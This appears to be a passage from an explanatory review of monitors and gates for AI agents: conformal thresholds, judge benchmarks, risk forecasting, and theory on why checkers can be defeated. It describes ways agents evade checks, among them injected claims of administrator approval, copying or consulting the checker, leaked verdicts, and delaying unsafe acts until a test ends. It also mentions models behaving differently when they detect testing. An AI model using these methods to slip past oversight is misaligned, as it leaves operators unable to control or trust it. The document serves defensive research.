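Blocking only messages with high scores gives a 20% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. Blocking those with medium scores too gives a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. To get a 10% miss rate, the gate can block every message with a high score and a random two-thirds of those with medium scores, for a false-alarm rate of about 7.3%. No other rule using these scores has a lower false-alarm rate at that miss rate, because blocking any messages with low scores instead would catch fewer bad messages for each harmless one blocked.

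The limit depends on the information the gate has. A better judge might extract more from the same message, but no judge can separate two cases that look identical to it. If the gate receives only "The left road is clear", it can't distinguish an honest message from one that hides a fallen tree. A camera on the road could lower the limit.

Ray tested whether a judge does better when told who asked for an action. The test used 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair proposed the same action, but in one the user had requested it and in the other the instruction came from untrusted text. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance (50%). Adding the source helped only if the judge could use it. With the source, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and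 one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

### A guarantee from past examples

The Neyman-Pearson limit assumes that the shares in the table are known. Conformal risk control can set a threshold from a limited number of examples and still guarantee an average miss rate.

Suppose the operator has 99 known bad messages and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. The judge scores all 99 for risk, and the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The gate blocks every message at or above the threshold. A new bad message gets through only if it scores below the threshold, which would place it among the five lowest of all 100. If it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance of this is at most 5%.

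With n bad examples and a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down. If k is zero, the gate must block everything. With a 5% target, the gate therefore needs at least 19 bad examples before it can let anything through. The guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but the gate may then have to block almost every message.

The argument depends on exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution (*NL2RCtrl*, 2026). Ray requires the bad examples and the bad messages that the gate later receives to be exchangeable, so the new messages must not be systematically harder to recognise than the examples.

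The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples and future messages from the stated distribution. A particular threshold may still miss more than 5% of bad messages, and the miss rate may vary between kinds of bad message. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms.

To keep the total risk over a 20-message run to at most 10%, Ray's simplest method allows a miss rate of 0.5% per message, which requires at least 199 examples of bad messages. A second method treats each past run as one example and uses the lowest score of any bad message in it. This avoids dividing the risk by 20, but it requires past and future runs to be exchangeable as wholes.

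#### The comparison of 23 judges

Ray gave 23 AI judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Each judge rated how likely each requested action was to break a safety or security policy. Across the judges, the probability of rating a randomly chosen attacker's goal above a randomly chosen user request ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%.

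Gemma-2-9B, the judge that Ray had chosen as a reference, scored 81.3%. No judge was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. Larger models weren't consistently better either, but the sample was too small to show that the judges were equally good.

Ray then repeatedly split the instructions in half, using one half to set each judge's threshold and the other to test it. At a 5% target for missed attacks, every judge had to block everything, because half of 35 attacks is fewer than the 19 examples required. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of attacks but blocked 78.0% of ordinary requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, with an upper confidence limit of 26.4%, so the test didn't establish that it met the target.

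The 23 judges and four targets made 92 combinations. In 24 of these, the gate blocked everything, and in another 26, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate was within the target. In the remaining 42, the measured miss rate was within the target but the upper limit was not.

These results are probably worse than a well-designed gate would achieve, because the judges saw only the instructions and not who gave them or what happened before. AgentDojo's labels may also measure something other than risk, since they record whether an instruction came from the user or the attacker. Models from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with these labels. The models may make the same mistakes, or some attackers' instructions may look harmless out of context. Without human reviewers, Ray can't determine which explanation is right.

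### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A judge's error rates on recorded messages may not predict how well a gate will work, because an agent can respond to being blocked. Ray proves this with two systems, which we can call Calm and Stubborn. In both, the first message has a 10% chance of being bad, and if the gate delivers it, the second message is harmless. If the gate blocks the first message, Calm's second message is still harmless, but Stubborn's has a 10% chance of being bad.

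Suppose the judge gives every message the same score. To guarantee that no bad message gets through, the gate must block Calm's first message and both of Stubborn's. On average, it then blocks 0.9 harmless messages per run for Calm and 1.8 for Stubborn. Recordings made without a gate are statistically identical for the two systems, so no analysis of them can reveal this difference.

Ray also ran a real agent on 949 AgentDojo cases under each of three conditions:

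| Judge in the gate | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most actions. In office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of actions and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge used a higher threshold, and its effect on attacks across all tasks wasn't statistically significant.

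In the 389 paired reruns described earlier, the gate with the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks and was followed by five new ones. With the larger judge, it prevented 29 and was followed by 22 new ones. Ray tried three thresholds for Gemma-2-9B on banking and messaging tasks, and none significantly reduced attacks.

An agent's reaction can also help. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four gates to an airline customer-service agent. The gates used fixed rules and the booking database instead of an AI judge, and gave a reason for each rejection. The agent could then make a new plan, and its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. One gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but another was right only 5% of the time. Even a gate with fixed rules therefore needs testing, because its rules may not match the policy.

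Ray recommends using rules wherever the facts are available, and a judge only for what remains. Checking a spending limit, for example, requires arithmetic and a reliable record of payments, so an AI judge would only add mistakes.

### Estimating the risk of a future violation

Some monitors estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later, so that they can intervene in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, does this with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. It gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

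The monitor learns the probabilities by counting what happened in recorded runs. Suppose that, with the stove on, the robot eventually turns it off in 80% of cases and leaves the kitchen first in the other 20%. Once it has left, it returns in time 70% of the time. If x is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen, then

x = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.93. Once the robot has left, the probability is 0.7 × 0.93, or about 0.65. If the monitor intervenes when the probability falls below 0.9, it does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen and acts when it leaves.

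Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The monitor intervened when the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the agent seems the better compromise here, since stopping it prevents most of the useful work as well.

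In a driving simulator, the monitor warned of the violation before it happened in all seven test scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and there were no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 100%, so they carried no information.

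ProbGuard can offer a statistical guarantee about its probabilities, but these experiments had too few runs to support it. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task or scenario. By their own calculation, the household models needed at least 530 runs, and the driving models needed at least 185 even for a weaker guarantee. More runs wouldn't correct a model whose states leave out something important. For example, if the robot is more likely to forget the stove after a phone call, and the states don't record phone calls, the estimates will be wrong.

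*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results, and updates this model while the agent runs. For a program-repair agent, the monitor can estimate the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of steps, and raise an alarm if the agent seems stuck. The system is a proof of concept. Developers define the states by hand, and Koohestani reports no miss or false-alarm rates.

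A language model can also make the forecast directly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested gates that blocked actions based on such forecasts. Safety scores rose for all four agents on digital tasks. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for three. Using the gates also took about six times as much text processing on the digital tasks and three times as much on the household ones.

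Risk forecasts became less reliable further into the future. Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider rather than from accurate prediction.

### When the messages change

An error rate measured on one set of messages may not hold for another. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of the Claude Code judge in scenarios where the user's permission was often unclear. The judge missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, compared with the 17% Anthropic had measured on other cases.

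Conformal guarantees can fail for the same reason. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that received the correct answers afterwards didn't certify any of the 16. This safeguard is useful, but somebody has to supply the correct answers for a property like "misleading".

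Separate thresholds for different parts of an action may hold up better than a single one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes a test that set thresholds on three groups of AgentDojo tasks and then applied the gate to a fourth. A single calibrated threshold kept violations within a 2% limit in 12 of 24 conditions, while separate thresholds for each field of a tool call did so in all 24.

Another approach is to update the threshold during use. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, note that existing methods of this kind limit only the long-run average error rate, so they allow periods with many errors. Their method limits the error rate among the actions taken so far at every moment, up to a margin that shrinks as the number of actions grows. They designed it for models trained on tasks with verifiable answers, and whether an action is "ethical" has no verifiable answer.

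None of these averages covers an agent that adapts to the judge. Bad messages written to get past a judge are not exchangeable with ordinary bad messages, because the agent selects them for low scores. Ray demonstrated this by adding a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges and showed no clear change for the other three. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 22.9% to 80.0%.

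Ray also calculates a limit on the risk under attack. Suppose the operator has limited the risk of a violation in a run of k steps to δ, and rewriting a message can raise the miss rate by at most η. The risk under attack is at most δ + kη. With 20 steps, δ = 10% and η = 20 percentage points, this limit is 410%, so it guarantees nothing.

The operator can restore the guarantee by setting a stricter threshold in advance, but only if η is known to be smaller than δ/k, which is half a percentage point in this example. Trying out attacks can't establish that bound, because somebody may later find a rewrite that works better than any tested.

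## Whether agents can consult their checker, and how often it matters

An agent that rewrites its messages to get past a judge does better if it can find out how the judge will respond. Program A can't work without this information, because it chooses its message by reversing the checker's answer.

In Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model, any robot's program can call the P-module. They argue that if a module could reconstruct how a robot decides, "nothing prevents a robot from utilizing the very module" in its own decisions. This is true if the module is a published program small enough for a robot to run, but not if the observer keeps it on a separate computer that robots can't reach.

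### An agent that defies every prediction

Philosophers discussed a similar argument about people in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined someone whose strongest wish is to falsify any prediction of what they will choose. The person can easily do so if the predictor announces the prediction. Scriven argued that a secret prediction fails too if the person knows what information the predictor has and can finish the same calculation before choosing, because the person can then work out the prediction and do something else.

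A person who can't copy the prediction could choose at random among n equally likely options, and the predictor would then be right with probability 1/n. Copying the prediction and then choosing differently reduces this probability to zero.

Scriven concluded that no amount of information would make such a person predictable. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that his argument relies on a hidden premise that the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. Suppose the person has time for 1,000 steps before choosing, and the predictor needs 1,100 steps to follow them all. The person can't copy a calculation of 1,100 steps, so the prediction holds. With 2,000 steps the person could copy it, but the predictor would then need more than 2,000 steps to follow the longer calculation. They can't both finish if each needs more steps than the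 other has.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor there could be a person who defeats it, but they see no reason to believe that one person could defeat every possible predictor, which is what Scriven wanted to show. Giving the person unlimited time doesn't fix Scriven's argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and the two would then follow each other's calculations forever.

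The theorem about robots establishes only the weaker claim. For any feasible checker, one can construct a program A that it fails to judge correctly, but a different checker may be right about A. Requiring the checker to be feasible serves the same purpose as Scriven's premise, since it guarantees that the observer's call and the robot's call both finish. Lewis and Richardson read Scriven's argument as a proof that the premise is false. Theorem 2 can likewise be read as a proof that no checker robots can feasibly run is always right.

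#### Predictions as causes

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the paradox isn't about speed. They require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time that leaves the agent long enough to respond. Let p be the prediction and a the action, each either 0 or 1. In a deterministic world, the initial state fixes both values but doesn't guarantee that p = a, which a correct prediction requires. If the agent learns p and does the opposite, then a = 1 − p. The prediction is then correct only if p = 1 − p, which is false for both 0 and 1.

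An observer outside this world could still predict the action, because nothing the observer concludes can affect the agent. Rummens and Cuypers therefore reject Scriven's claim that the available information can't imply a correct prediction. The predictor may even compute that it will print 0 and that the agent will then choose 1. But it can't print a correct prediction, because if it printed 1 instead, the agent would choose 0.

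The agent in this example can be as simple as a circuit that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1. It doesn't need free will or unusual intelligence. Ismael likewise notes in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it is easy to show such a device is physically possible. The halting problem doesn't cause the contradiction, because the circuit always finishes and anyone can work out what it will do.

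Rummens and Cuypers also consider a very fast predictor that answers just before the agent acts. They object that it could succeed by waiting until the agent has no time left to react, which hardly counts as predicting. This objection doesn't matter to someone who runs a gate, because the gate inspects a message the agent has already chosen, and that is often all the operator needs.

### When the checker is private

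An agent that knows how a predictor works may be able to repeat its calculation, even if the prediction is hidden. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the agent must have gathered the necessary information earlier, directly or through others. Whether a private checker is protected therefore depends on what agents can learn about it and what calculations they can run.

#### Copying the method

Suppose the operator keeps the checker on a locked computer, but the checker's design is public and a robot has enough memory to run it. The robot can then run its own copy on the same inputs. Program A still works because it needs only the checker's answer, which it can get from the copy.

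If the operator also keeps the design secret, writing program A for this checker becomes much harder. The checker still can't be right about every program, because one possible program contains a copy of the checker's code, and the checker is wrong about that program whether or not anybody has written it. Secrecy can therefore protect an operator who only needs the checker to work on the agents that actually turn up.

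#### More computing power

Program A does not work against a checker that is too large for any robot to run or too slow for a robot to copy in time. By the time-budget theorem, a checker that is always right must take roughly as many steps on some programs as the programs themselves may take. This is feasible if the checker has a faster computer. Suppose an agent has one second to act and the checker's computer is 100 times as fast. If the checker needs ten steps to simulate each of the agent's steps, it still finishes in a tenth of a second, and the agent could not repeat that calculation in the remaining time.

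Lewis and Richardson's predictor succeeds in this situation, but it loses its advantage if the agent can rent an equally fast computer. Rummens and Cuypers make a similar point about predictors in general, which is that for any predictor, one can imagine an agent that calculates faster.

#### Hidden data

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's module receives only the two programs and the target's state and situation, all of which the sender can obtain. A real checker might also use information that the agent lacks, such as records from other robots. If the checker's answer depends on this information, an agent that copies its method can still get a different answer. Hidden data prevents the contradiction but doesn't guarantee that the checker predicts correctly.

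The agent may also be mistaken about what the checker knows. Scriven notes that a badly informed predictor can then succeed by luck. The person being predicted expects a sophisticated prediction and does the opposite, which happens to match the crude prediction actually made.

Using hidden information tends to reveal it. Scriven argues that if a predictor acts on its predictions, the other side will notice that its own estimates were wrong and will improve them or start choosing at random. He therefore advises a predictor with secret data to save it for when the stakes are high. A safety monitor can rarely hold back in this way, because it has to intervene whenever an agent is about to do harm, and each intervention gives the agent's developer some evidence about how the monitor works.

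The result of a check can leak in the same way, and a leak is enough for the robot that waits for its verdict. Even if the verifier keeps the verdict secret, a robot on the street can infer that it passed if the operator puts only approved robots there.

#### Two checkers

An agent may be unable to defy several predictors at once. Scriven observes that someone with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. At the junction, program A can send only two messages, one legal and one illegal, so if two checkers disagree about which it will send, one of them must be right. This helps the operator only if they know which checker the agent is consulting. If it is the public checker, a private checker could predict that the public one will be wrong. The pair would still fail on a program that contained copies of both and always did the opposite of what the private checker predicted.

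#### Programs that never ask

Neither secrecy nor a faster computer helps the checker against reductions from the halting problem, because the robots in those proofs never consult it.

Pérez-Acle calculates what would be enough for a checker to decide all three requirements for programs with unlimited memory. With an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for all ordinary programs, the checker could decide whether any given ordinary program ever opens the safe, by determining whether a search for that moment would stop. It still couldn't always decide whether a program answers every request, because that involves a separate search for each of infinitely many requests. Confidentiality, in Pérez-Acle's sense, is equally hard. Deciding all three would require a stronger device that solves the halting problem for machines equipped with the weaker one.

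The table shows which constructions can make each kind of checker wrong, assuming the checker is a deterministic algorithm that tries to predict agents' behaviour. It excludes gates that inspect finished messages, because an agent can know a gate's verdict in advance without making it wrong.

| Checker | Program A and Cohen's virus | The robot that waits for its verdict | Reductions from halting |
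|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can call it | Work | Works | Work if agents' memory or inputs are unlimited |
| Private, but agents can run a copy | Work | Works | Same condition |
| Private, and agents can't run a copy in time | Fail | Works only if the verdict leaks | Same condition |
| Private, with an answer that depends on hidden data | Fail | Works only if the verdict leaks | Same condition |

### What random answers gain

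Randomizing the answers also stops an agent from learning exactly what the observer will be told. Theorem 2 covers only deterministic modules, so the figures below come from a short calculation about program A, not from the literature.

When program A meets program A, the checker's answer is wrong exactly when the sender receives the same answer. If the sender uses an imperfect copy of the checker that agrees with it in 90% of these cases, the checker is wrong in 90% of them.

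If the checker instead returns "yes" with probability p, independently on each call, the error rate is p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both calls return the same answer. This rate is at least one half, and equals one half only when p = 1/2.

A more careful agent could call the checker many times and act against whichever answer it gives more often. The checker would then be wrong whenever it gave the observer that answer. If the agent can obtain the observer's random numbers, the checker is always wrong.

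| Probability of "yes" | Error if the agent asks once | Error if the agent asks many times first | Error if they share random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 100% |

Repeating a random checker and taking the majority answer makes it less reliable here, although this usually makes random methods more reliable. The agent can take a majority too, and the two majorities will almost always agree unless p is one half.

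Randomness therefore gives the checker an even chance on this encounter instead of certain failure, as long as the random numbers stay private. It doesn't help against the reductions. Pérez-Acle proves that if a random checker had at least a two-thirds chance of giving the right answer about every program, an ordinary algorithm could always give the right answer. The algorithm would simulate the checker for more and more steps, trying every possible sequence of coin tosses, and add up the probability of each answer. The right answer's total would eventually pass one half, while the wrong answer's total would never exceed one third. The algorithm could then report whichever answer had passed one half. But no algorithm can decide this question, so no such checker can exist.

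### Forecasts that stay right when published

A prediction can still be correct when agents know about it. An agent that always follows the prediction it reads makes every prediction true. Other agents react to a prediction without simply obeying it or, like program A, defying it.

In an election, for example, some of a candidate's supporters may stay at home when a poll predicts an easy win. Suppose that a forecast of x% therefore leads to an actual vote of 70 − x/4%. A forecast of 56% is then right, because 70 − 56/4 = 56. More generally, some forecast must be right if the vote changes continuously with the forecast. The vote can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

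Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this argument in 1954 about public forecasts of social events, and Herbert Simon made it about elections. Scriven objects that a small change in the forecast may cause a large change in the vote. Suppose the candidate gets 54% after any forecast of 50% or less, but only 48% after a higher forecast, because some supporters switch sides once victory looks certain. No forecast can then be right, because any forecast of 50% or less is too low and any higher forecast is too high. Even if reactions are continuous, the forecaster has to know how people would respond to each possible forecast.

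The same reasoning applies to a checker that reports a probability instead of "yes" or "no". Let x be the reported probability that A's next message will be illegal, and suppose A becomes slightly more careful when x is high, so that the true probability is 0.3 − 0.2x. A report of 25% is then correct, even though A has read it. If A instead defies the report gradually, sending an illegal message with probability 1 − x, the only correct report is 50%, which is of little use to the observer.

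Program A reacts with a jump. If it sends the illegal message whenever x is below one half and the legal message otherwise, the true probability is always 0 or 1, and no report matches it. Continuity can therefore help with agents known to react gradually, but it can't support a checker for all programs, because programs that react with a jump are easy to write.

### How often simple tests fail

The proofs show that for every checker there is a program that defeats it, but not how common such programs are. Pérez-Acle used simulations to study both the programs constructed in the proofs and programs not designed to deceive a checker.

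#### Programs built to defeat a gatekeeper

In one simulation, a generator took a gatekeeper's code and wrote a program that gets the gatekeeper's verdict on that same program and then does the opposite. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers this way, each with eight time budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps.

One gatekeeper simulated the program for the whole budget. It was right about all eight of its opponents, because they ran out of time before they could respond. It was also right in all 40 cases of a separate set of harmless test programs. The other seven gatekeepers used the following methods:

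- simulating half the budget;
- simulating a number of steps equal to the square root of the budget;
- searching the code for the forbidden instruction;
- judging by the program's length;
- always permitting;
- always forbidding;
- tossing a coin.

Each gatekeeper was wrong about its own opponent at every budget. The gatekeeper that always forbids was wrong because its opponent then does nothing, which is safe. The coin-tossing gatekeeper was wrong all eight times, presumably because the simulation used repeatable random numbers, so its opponent could get the same toss. With private random numbers, it would probably have been right about four times.

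These opponents had full access to the gatekeeper's code, so the results confirm that the construction works as proved. They don't show how often anyone would write such a program.

#### Random programs

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they would eventually open the safe. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe was still closed.

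At a length of 4 instructions, an 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs. Longer programs were more likely to open the safe after the test had ended:

| Length of test | Share of unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, because the slowest unsafe program opened the safe at step 123.

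This is good evidence that short tests work well on random programs of this size. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". However, the error rates exclude programs whose correct classification Pérez-Acle couldn't determine, and these may include some of the hardest cases.

#### An error that longer tests don't remove

Errors were more persistent for confidentiality. The test ran each program with two different secrets and compared what the two runs had published by the end. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the permitted programs, depending on program length. Longer tests didn't help, since a test of 1,024 steps wrongly rejected 5,433 programs and one of 4,096 steps rejected 5,434.

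All these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. For example, a program might publish "0" every three steps with one secret and every five steps with the other. Its complete outputs are identical, so it satisfies Pérez-Acle's rule. But after the first few steps, one run is always ahead, so a test that compares the two outputs at a fixed moment finds a difference. The test could ignore the extra output from the faster run, but then it would also permit a program that publishes something with one secret and nothing with the other, which is a real leak.

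None of these programs consulted a checker or was designed to deceive one. They were rare, and the test wrongly rejected them, so some useful work was lost but no secret leaked.

#### From random programs to agents

Someone who wants an unsafe program to pass a test can design it to wait until the test is over, which a random program would do only by chance. The program counts down from a chosen number d and then opens the safe, at step 2d + 3 in Pérez-Acle's model. With d = 63, it opens the safe at step 129, just after the end of a 128-step test that caught every unsafe program in the random sample. The programmer needs only a rough idea of the test's length, not the checker's code or verdict, and can choose a very large d in case the test is longer than expected.

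Delays can also arise without malice. Pérez-Acle's program that opens the safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is false passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program searched for a square number of at least one million, and tests that ran long enough caught it at step 1,001.

Selection can also make rare failures common. About one in 200 random 24-instruction programs was unsafe but passed the 8-step test. If a developer generated many programs, discarded those that failed the test and kept those that did best on a task where opening the safe helped, the proportion of unsafe programs among those kept could be far higher. This could happen without the developer intending it or any program consulting the checker.

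Developers train today's agents, often with automatic tests, so training could select for agents that defeat a checker, even though most aren't written to do so. Researchers have also reported that some language models behave differently when there are signs of testing or monitoring. Such an agent doesn't need to know the checker's verdict, because it can behave well whenever it detects a test. The low failure rates for random programs therefore may not hold for trained agents, so an operator would have to measure them again, preferably under conditions the agents can't distinguish from ordinary use.
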